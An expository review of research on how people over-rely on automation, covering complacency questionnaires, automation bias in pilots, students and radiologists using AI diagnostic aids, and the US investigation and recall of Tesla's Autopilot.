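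Hollnagel and Dekker have since widened the complaint. They argue that human factors treats variation in how people work as a fault to be trained or designed away, although many systems function only because people adapt to them. In one of their examples, a hospital introduced new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but the staff could not easily follow rapid changes in blood pressure on it. Before each operation, they plugged in cables, labelled channels and arranged windows until they had a screen they could use. Theories built on missed failures leave out cases like this, in which people go to a lot of trouble to keep watching.

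### Complacent people and trusting people

If false beliefs about machines lead people to stop watching them, those who think most highly of machines should miss the most failures. Researchers can test this with the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman about how prone people are to complacency. People rate how much they agree with 20 statements, such as that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller. Singh and his colleagues developed the scale with 139 students and got similar results from another 175.

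Reviewers have disagreed about the results. Lee and See report that high scorers caught far more failures of a steady automated system than low scorers did, but Parasuraman and Manzey report the opposite.

The summary of the original study, *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993), gives some support to Parasuraman and Manzey. Among the high scorers, people with higher scores tended to detect a smaller share of the failures (a correlation of −0.42). The summary does not compare high scorers with low scorers, so both reviews could be partly right. High scorers might have done better than low scorers as a group, even though those with the highest scores tended to do worst within it.

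The study by Singh and colleagues is too small to establish Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust. It had 24 participants, none of them pilots. If half were high scorers, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.80 to 0.20, which includes zero. If the 24 were split evenly between steady and varying automation, and again between high and low scorers, each detection rate that Lee and See report comes from six people. Singh and colleagues called the relationship modest. They also found that people who felt more energetic at the start caught more failures early on with the steady system, and that being an introvert or an extrovert made no difference.

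A later experiment found a clearer effect, but one that is harder to interpret. In a study by Prinzel and colleagues that Gawron summarises, 40 students did the same three kinds of task in two 40-minute sessions. Those who scored above the median on the complacency scale were worse at monitoring the automated system and also at tracking, which they did by hand with a joystick. Someone who neglects the gauges because they trust the computer should have more attention left for tracking and, if anything, do it better.

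The questionnaire results suggest the same thing. Scores on the complacency scale correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people get bored. The first correlation means that the complacency scale and the lapses questionnaire shared about half their variance. The scale may partly have been identifying absent-minded people, who would miss things whatever they believed about computers.

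Evidence about trust in the particular machine is no stronger. Ranes and colleagues found that Army aviators left the automation on for about as long whether they trusted it or not, though the experiment measured use rather than monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies examining the effects of trust, system reliability, display complexity and experience with the system on monitoring. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching displays for failures.

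A correlation between trust and missed failures is hard to interpret when the machines being compared differ in reliability. People trust a more reliable machine more. They also see it fail less often, so they get less practice at spotting failures and have less reason to look for them. Trust and missed failures could rise together even if trust had no effect on watching. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to change people's opinion of a machine without changing the machine, for instance by telling two groups different things about the same gauges.

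## Why people accept wrong advice

Many machines advise people as well as doing work for them. Suppose a newspaper sub-editor runs a story about a medical trial through a program that checks spelling and usage. The program does not flag "form" where the reporter meant "from", and she misses the mistake. This is an *omission error*: someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Later in the story, the program suggests changing "causal" to "casual", and she accepts, although the rest of the sentence shows that "causal" was right. This is a *commission error*: someone follows a machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it available.

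Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, attributed both errors to automation bias, the use of a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition favours the explanation that people take the advice as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence. But a sub-editor who read the whole sentence, thought hard and still deferred to the program would print the same mistake without taking a shortcut.

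### Three proposed causes

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed that people accept wrong advice from machines because they want to save effort, defer to the machine as an authority, and feel that they share responsibility with it. Dzindolet and colleagues borrowed these three explanations for their own experiments.

The idea of shared responsibility draws on research into *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five of her studies, Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of 75 per cent as many uses for a common object as people working alone. Those in groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. If a computer counts as a member of the group, the sub-editor will read less carefully because the program is also checking the text.

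Of the three, only deference to authority is itself a belief about the machine. The other two also depend on a belief about it, since nobody would save effort by copying a program they thought useless, but that belief can be accurate.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an article based partly on an interview with Skitka, gives self-doubt as another reason. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he is the one who has missed something. He misjudges himself, much like the operators in Lee and Moray's plant who underrated their own skill.

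### Engine fires in the simulator

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes an early experiment in which airline crews had to choose between two damaged engines. The computer indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Some crews had a paper checklist, and others had an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75 per cent followed the wrong advice and shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper.

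The gap is large, but it may come from only a few crews. Groups as small as four crews could produce exactly those percentages, and a gap that size would arise by chance between two such groups nearly half the time.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published the better-known experiment in 1998. Airline pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. When the automation failed without an alert, the pilots missed the failure 55 per cent of the time. The computer also displayed a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported, and every pilot shut down the healthy engine.

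A small sample matters less when the result is this lopsided. Even with only 20 pilots, a unanimous result would imply that at least 86 per cent of similar pilots would do the same (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). The small sample matters more for the omission errors, where the true rate could be well above or below 55 per cent. Some later articles credit both results to a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but that paper reports a different experiment, on students.

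### What the pilots said afterwards

According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. During the flight, the pilots shut down the engine on the warning message alone. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In the debriefing, 67 per cent also remembered seeing at least one of the other signs, though none had been present.

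The pilots correctly said that the message could be wrong, and they knew what they should check before acting on it, so they would have learned little from a course on the warning system's limits. This is some of the best evidence that people can follow bad advice without overrating its source. Sarter and Woods similarly found that airline pilots explained a feature of the flight computer correctly and then did not use that knowledge in flight.

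The false memories may have formed before the pilots shut the engine down. If a pilot already believed that a second instrument showed a fire, he was following his own rule when he shut the engine down. His false belief was about the engine, and the warning had probably caused it. Mosier (2009) takes roughly this view in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*. She calls the effect "false coherence", a tendency to see what one expects to see, and suggests that experience may encourage it. A pilot who has learned which signs go together may see some of them and believe he saw the rest.

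But the pilots may have formed these memories after the shutdown. Someone who has just shut down an engine has a motive to recall good reasons when a researcher asks why. Researchers can't tell from the debriefing when the memories formed. To find out, they would have to freeze the simulator at the moment of the shutdown and ask the pilots what the instruments showed, or track the pilots' eyes.

Neither account covers the one-third of pilots who remembered no other sign of fire. They broke a rule they endorsed minutes or hours later. Perhaps they endorsed it only because the question was leading, since few people would write that one message is enough after being reminded of five other indicators. Pilots also have time to think of the rule when filling in a form, which they may not have when facing a fire warning.

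### Students with perfect gauges

The 1999 experiment made it clearer what people knew. As Skitka describes it, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when one of several gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

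Across 100 events, the aid gave no instructions on six and wrong instructions on another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail in either way, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. All of the students remembered that the gauges and map were accurate.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

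Even so, the aid did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. A student who always obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, so relying heavily on it was better than ignoring it, though worse than checking it. The commission errors are easier to call misuse than the omission errors, because a glance at the relevant gauge would have shown that an instruction was wrong, whereas students could catch events the aid missed only by watching everything while steering with the joystick.

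On average, the students underestimated the aid. They thought it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Yet they followed it when it contradicted gauges that they knew to be perfect.

The average hid differences between students. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's commentary reverses this relationship, apparently by treating the estimated failure rate as a measure of reliability. The correlation is what one would expect if belief affects reliance, but reliance could also affect belief. A student who checked the gauges would have caught more wrong instructions and so raised her estimate of the failure rate.

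Students who said that the aid made them more accurate also made more commission errors (correlation 0.59), as did those who said that it let them hand over responsibility (0.66). With 39 students, the 95 per cent intervals for these correlations overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them which cause matters more. The students answered these questions at the end, and someone who had let the aid do the monitoring might agree that it took over responsibility simply because that described what had happened.

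The evidence that people accept wrong advice to save effort is weaker than one might expect. Students with the aid rated the task as no easier and their effort as no lower, and they tracked the target no better. If they had saved effort by not checking the aid's advice, at least one of these measures would probably have improved.

Skitka tested shared responsibility more directly by adding a second person. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. On average, they missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54 per cent of its wrong instructions. Having a partner made no detectable difference. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31 per cent, they would both have missed only about 10 per cent. The partners may have relied on each other as well as on the aid. They were also busy, since the co-pilot had 75 multiplication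 problems to solve.

### Not looking or not believing

A person who follows a computer's wrong advice may have checked the gauges and disbelieved them, or may not have checked them at all. To find out which, Skitka presented both sources together on paper to 70 students. They read about an aircraft whose computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. They then made 18 choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges.

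Skitka scored each choice for the computer as +1 and each choice for the gauges as −1. The average was 0.01, so the students had almost no overall preference. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Similar studies about a car and a nuclear power plant also found no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look for other evidence, rather than because they look and then discount it.

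This counts against deference to authority as an explanation, because people in awe of computers should have favoured them on paper too. But the students only said what they would do, and the 1998 pilots show that this can differ greatly from what people do in a simulator. Cockpits also don't display a reliability figure for each instrument.

The car and nuclear studies suggest another possible cause, a preference for acting over doing nothing. When one source recommended acting and the other doing nothing, students leaned towards acting if doing nothing seemed dangerous or acting seemed to have little downside. A fire warning calls for action, so this preference may explain some of the pilots' apparent deference to the computer.

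Research on time pressure supports the idea that people fail to look. Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots diagnosed problems from cockpit information that sometimes conflicted. The pilots took longer and double-checked more when it did, so they were not trusting it blindly. When they had to hurry, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

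### Advice that pilots cannot easily check

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can make it hard to control, but pilots cannot see the tail, so they cannot check it for ice by looking. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), engineers and psychologists designing a system to detect icing, surveyed airline pilots and received 386 replies. They found gaps and misconceptions in what pilots knew about icing, and 93 per cent of the pilots said looking for ice was their main way of detecting it.

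The project considered two kinds of display to help pilots. A *status display* shows pilots information about the ice and leaves them to decide what to do. A *command display* recommends an action, so they can skip working out a response from the diagnosis.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had a display that gave commands, nine had a display that gave information without commands, and nine had neither. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots with no display, particularly if it came as a command.

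One explanation is that a command makes it easier to stop thinking. A pilot who reads "tail ice" must still recall the right response, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is not behaving as it would with an iced tail. But the experiment is weaker evidence of misuse than the engine fires. If a display is usually right and a pilot cannot check it quickly, following it may be the best policy, even though the pilot will do badly whenever it is wrong. Misconceptions about icing would make checking even harder, and better knowledge of the display would not correct them.

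### Missing marks on mammograms

Radiologists used computers to search mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, before most doctors used AI. An older type of aid marks areas that may show cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. If the aid doesn't mark a cancer, the radiologist may miss it, which is an omission error.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 professional readers to examine 60 cases with a computer aid that marks possible cancers. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the aid would miss 20 of these cancers, marking either the wrong place or nothing at all. The readers missed so many cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they gave the same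 cases to 19 other readers without the aid. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's summary, readers without the aid detected 46 per cent of the cancers it had left unmarked, while readers with it detected 21 per cent.

Because the second study was an afterthought, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. But the readers with the aid probably didn't do worse because they were less skilled, since 12 of those 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

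A false belief about the machine may well have contributed here. All 20 readers had used the aid in an earlier trial, where it failed on about 30 per cent of cancers. In the new set it failed on 67 per cent, and the researchers had deliberately made the change hard to notice.

A missing mark would also have been evidence against cancer if the aid had performed as well as its reputation suggested. In an earlier evaluation it had correctly marked about 90 per cent of cancers, so it should have left at most 10 per cent unmarked. It left 27 per cent of the healthy cases in this set unmarked. A reader who thought a case equally likely to be cancer or not could therefore lower the chance of cancer from 50 to 27 per cent on seeing no mark (10 ÷ (10 + 27)). That reasoning is sound, but the 90 per cent figure was badly wrong for these cases. The study cannot show how many readers reasoned this way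 and how many just searched unmarked images less carefully.

### Newer aids for reading images

Current systems often propose a diagnosis or a level of risk, which makes commission errors easier to study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

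These gaps include both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help given by right ones. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 50 per cent unaided, about half of their 60-point drop would come from losing the help of right suggestions, not from being misled by wrong ones.

The study also deliberately built trust in the system by making its first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. A program with a constant error rate of 30 per cent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of getting its first ten right (0.7¹⁰), so the radiologists had good reason to think the system was more accurate than it proved to be.

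Other studies compare how the same people perform with and without automation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Each group had only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI did not affect the very experienced readers.

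The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), where people interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points after incorrect feedback. Giving their own answer first may have protected them.

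In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 84.0 per cent of cases when the estimate was right and 67.3 per cent when it was wrong. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was only 2 out of 5, so they seem to have followed advice they distrusted.

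Splitting the trainees by experience removes most of the puzzle. The advanced trainees gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1, and their accuracy was almost the same with right estimates (90.7 per cent) as with wrong ones (89.3 per cent). The junior trainees gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3, and their accuracy fell from 77.3 per cent with right estimates to 45.3 per cent with wrong ones. The wrong estimates therefore misled the group that believed them more. Skill could explain both results, because someone who can read the findings well needs the estimate less and can more easily see that it is wrong.

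Correct beliefs may not always stop people from following wrong advice. Wrong estimates cut the trainees' accuracy in choosing the next step by 16.7 percentage points, but their accuracy in categorising the findings by only 10.7. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees who read the findings correctly can still follow misleading advice on what to do about them, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two falls is small. Warnings do not reliably stop people from following bad advice either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

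In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training who revised a mammogram's rating said that sometimes the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. Deference to authority therefore seems to play some part in reading images, as far as people can report their own motives.

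Eye tracking shows that looking at less of an image can be reasonable. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) cites a study by Gommers and colleagues in which AI led readers of mammograms to spend longer on the suspicious areas and look at less of the breast overall, and their accuracy improved. A reader who searches this way sensibly saves effort on most images but does worse when the AI marks the wrong place.

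Outside experiments, doctors can base how they use an aid on convenience. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) found that some radiologists used the AI software for cases the AI had already labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest. One reason was that radiologists' marks did not transfer well between the two programs, which made it awkward to discuss suspicious cases with colleagues who used the other one. The researchers had to change their analysis because the cases read with AI were no longer comparable with those read without it.

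## Driver-assistance systems

Unlike the pilots and radiologists in these experiments, who had years of training, a driver can buy a car that steers and brakes by itself and take it onto a motorway the same day without reading the manual.

Many driver-assistance systems combine two features. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a set speed and slows the car when the vehicle in front slows. *Lane centring* steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes the combination as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is fully automated driving. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the car fails to deal with something. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

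Supervising a driver-assistance system is like checking a thermometer while brewing, but a failure on the road can cause a crash within seconds, so looking up once a minute is not enough.

### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla calls its Level 2 system Autopilot. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed a long investigation of it in April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because they had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

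- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.
- In 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface, such as a wet one.

NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, among the frontal collisions and no fatal crashes in the other two groups.

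For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible before the impact. The hazard was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in 8.

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph towards a stationary lorry, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. With five seconds' notice, the car stops about 55 metres short of the lorry. With two seconds' notice, it hits the lorry at about 52 mph, with little more than half its original kinetic energy.

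Of the 135 drivers whose reactions investigators could reconstruct, 82 per cent either did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

Fortune (2022) reported at an earlier stage of the investigation that many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla's test of attention required, but still took no action.

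NHTSA called the misuse "foreseeable", which placed part of the responsibility on Tesla. The driver relied on the car wrongly, but Tesla could have predicted this and designed against it. NHTSA thought Tesla had paired a system that did much of the driving with weak checks on whether anyone was supervising it. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and then switched its own steering off. Other manufacturers' systems paused their steering assistance and resumed it automatically, which made it easier for drivers to stay involved.

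The crash counts do not show how dangerous Autopilot is per mile. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of US crashes reported to the police. Most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so raw totals could also make Tesla look worse than companies that hear about fewer of their crashes.

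### What the drivers may have believed

NHTSA blamed the crashes on a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Each group of crashes fits a different false belief, but each can also be explained without any false belief.

| Crashes | False belief that could explain them | Explanation without one |
|---|---|---|
| 211 frontal collisions | The car will brake for anything in its way | The driver looked away, knowing the risk |
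| 145 on slippery roads | The system can cope with this surface | The driver did not notice that the road was slippery |
| 111 after accidental disengagement | The car is still steering | The driver was inattentive, or had too little time to correct the drift |

In the frontal collisions, a driver might have been reading a text message because she thought the car would stop by itself. Or she might have known that it might not and read the message anyway, as people do in cars with no automation. The car's data can't distinguish these cases, because the driver didn't press the brake pedal in either one.

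The accidental disengagements look most like the mode errors of airline pilots. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and may have felt no different. Tesla probably made this more likely by requiring drivers to apply a little force to the wheel to prove they were holding it. One driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while doing so.

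In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering, so any false belief about who was steering was brief. Someone watching the road would probably have seen the car drifting, and NHTSA considered the main cause to be inattention combined with the design.

The slippery-road cases are the weakest evidence that drivers held false beliefs about Autopilot. Tesla recommended against using it in these conditions, and some drivers may not have known that. Others may have known but misjudged the road, which is a mistake about the weather rather than the machine. Drivers also skid without Autopilot, and the count does not show how many of the 145 would have skidded anyway.

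The investigators worked from video, event recorders and data logs, so they had to infer drivers' expectations from the number who took no action.

### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the US with Autopilot, to update their software. Tesla acknowledged in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings.

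NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of Tesla's remedy. Tesla enlarged the warning text on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting in which overriding the steering cancelled the cruise control too, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver could tell that Autopilot was off.

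Only this last change dealt directly with a false belief, and drivers of recalled cars had to find it in a menu and turn it on. The other four were mainly meant to make drivers pay attention, although NHTSA had blamed the crashes partly on what drivers expected.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the original investigation. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, of which nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

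The 20 crashes show that the update did not solve the problem, though it may have reduced it. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month, in roughly the last year of pre-recall crashes it had analysed. The 20 occurred over about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. But the second count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update, and NHTSA did not say how far those cars had driven.

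NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding on whether the Autopilot recall remedy works. Tesla's first reply, in July 2024, is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). When NHTSA later opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, CBT News still listed Autopilot among the features under investigation. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

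Another investigation concerns a false belief that a driver could hardly avoid. Full Self-Driving also requires constant supervision and relies on cameras, which glare or airborne dust can impair. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) had reviewed by March, the system either did not detect the impairment or did not warn the driver until just before the impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead, or never detected it. A driver could know that glare affects cameras and still believe that they were working at that moment, much as the Royal Majesty's officers believed that their GPS still had a signal. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports nine incidents and one death, with more than three million cars affected.

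### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Experiments can show where drivers were looking, which most crash records don't include. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 drivers used a highly reliable but imperfect system on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to act to avoid hitting it.

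Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers had also told drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but this did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers can look at a threat with their hands on the wheel and still not understand that they need to act.

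This is stronger evidence for a mistaken expectation than anything in the Autopilot files, because it rules out looking away as the cause. Still, some drivers may instead have thought a rubbish bag was not worth swerving for, and people on a test track may assume that the researchers would not let them get hurt.

Even a correct expectation can lead a driver to rely on the car wrongly. Suppose a driver knows that her car nearly always brakes for stationary vehicles, and that it usually starts three seconds away from them. At 70 mph she approaches a stopped van and watches for the braking to begin. When it doesn't, she takes a second to react. She then has 63 metres left but needs 70 to stop, so she hits the van at about 23 mph. She was attentive and right about the car, but she waited to see whether it would brake until it was too late to stop in time herself.

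*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) reports similar behavior. When the car in front moved aside to reveal a slow vehicle, several participants were looking ahead but did not brake. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting was less reckless than on a public road, because their cruise control could slow for a moving vehicle and a safety driver sat behind them with a second steering wheel.

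Drivers supervising automation also react late in simulators. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers took their first relevant action significantly later when the car was steering and controlling its speed than when they were driving. Most of those driving by hand acted before they were forced to. A driver whose foot is already on the accelerator can ease off at the first sign of trouble, while a supervisor must first decide whether the car will handle it.

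### What owners believe

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the surveys in *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024). It reported that between 27 and 79 per cent of consumers had misperceptions about the limits of their cars' technology. The range comes from a 2018 survey with 1,380 responses, and it concerns crash-avoidance features such as warnings and emergency braking, not systems that steer and brake continuously.

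The two ends of the range refer to different misunderstandings. The lower figure is for people who did not know that a lane departure warning stays silent if they drift towards the side on which they are indicating. The upper figure is for people who did not know that blind spot warnings are not meant to detect vehicles passing extremely fast. In addition, 33 per cent did not understand that dirt, ice or snow can block the sensors for emergency braking.

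Such mistakes do not always lead to misuse. A driver who overrates her blind spot warning is no worse off if she still checks over her shoulder before every lane change, but if she has stopped checking, she may pull out in front of a speeding motorcycle.

In a study of 364 drivers cited by the GAO, nearly a third did not know that lane-keeping systems, which help steer the car, have difficulty with faded or missing lane markings. More than half did not know that the systems may work poorly on curvy roads. These false beliefs about operating conditions matter because drivers need to know when to take over.

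The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, surveyed 604 regular users of three partial automation systems in 2022. Depending on the system, between 12 per cent and half of users said they were comfortable letting it drive while they looked away from the road. More users felt comfortable texting or watching videos with the system on than with it off.

The people who admitted this use the systems regularly, but their comfort doesn't necessarily show what they believe the car can do, since some people are comfortable texting in ordinary cars. The differences between the systems are also hard to interpret, because the systems work differently and attract different buyers.

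Experience can correct a driver's false beliefs or create new ones. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study in which Beggiato and Krems gave people a correct, an incomplete or a wrong description of adaptive cruise control. The beliefs of those who started with wrong ideas became more accurate as they used the system. In a study by Itoh, drivers who had repeatedly seen cruise control slow down behind a stopping car came to expect it to brake also for a car that had already stopped, which it could not do.

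### Whether knowing the limits helps

The GAO reports that drivers with a realistic understanding of driver-assistance systems are more likely to use them as intended. This is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and careful drivers may be more likely to learn how their cars work.

Russell and colleagues varied what drivers were told independently of what the car could do. They modified an Infiniti so that its steering assistance could be more or less capable, and trained 96 people to expect one or the other. The training was wrong in half of the combinations of training and capability. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched a video or just drove. Midway through, the car either began to leave its lane or came upon a slow vehicle.

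On public roads, people whose training had described a more capable system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the car they had. This is good evidence that a belief can cause risky behaviour, because the researchers changed the belief without changing the machine. But neither the training nor the car's capability had a detectable effect on how quickly people responded to the surprise. With only 96 people spread over four combinations of training and car and two kinds of surprise, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

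The surprise led people in every group to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, and to look less at the texts and videos. Their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly, so they seem to have become more careful for some other reason, perhaps because they freshly remembered how the failure felt or suspected that the researchers had planned another surprise.

The GAO quotes a complaint to NHTSA from a driver whose car had swerved for no reason a few months before it crashed. The driver had eyes on the road and hands on the wheel the first time, and corrected the swerve. Despite that warning, the driver later looked away "for a quick minute to grab something from the back seat", and the car crossed two lanes and hit a barrier. The driver called the software "quite buggy", but only after the crash, when there was a motive to blame it.

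Drivers also use these systems where the manual advises against it. In a field test with about 50 drivers, some often used them on roads with intersections and heavy traffic, although the systems were not intended for such roads. The GAO found the same pattern in several studies. Drivers who do this may be ignoring the manual or may never have read it.

Some of the studies that the GAO reviewed concluded that teaching drivers that the technology is fallible, and how to use it, can be more effective than listing its specific limits. That would suit a driver who has to act before knowing whether the car will cope. A driver who has learned 20 situations in which the car will not brake may still wait for it to brake in another situation that it can't handle.

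### The dispute over names

NHTSA objected that Tesla's name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car share the work.

The GAO cites one experiment, by Singer and Jenness, with 90 participants. Branding that emphasised what a partly automated system could do, rather than its limits, made people more confident in the system and increased the potential for unsafe use. However, branding covers more than a name, and people's initial expectations of a car may change after they have driven it for a few weeks. The experiment supports NHTSA's concern about names but does not show how many crashes a different name would prevent.

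In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles filed a complaint seeking to suspend or revoke Tesla's manufacturer's licence, alleging that Tesla's advertisements made untrue or misleading statements about its driver-assistance technology. In 2025 the department threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), the department backed down after Tesla began phasing out the Autopilot name and specified when Full Self-Driving needs a driver's supervision.

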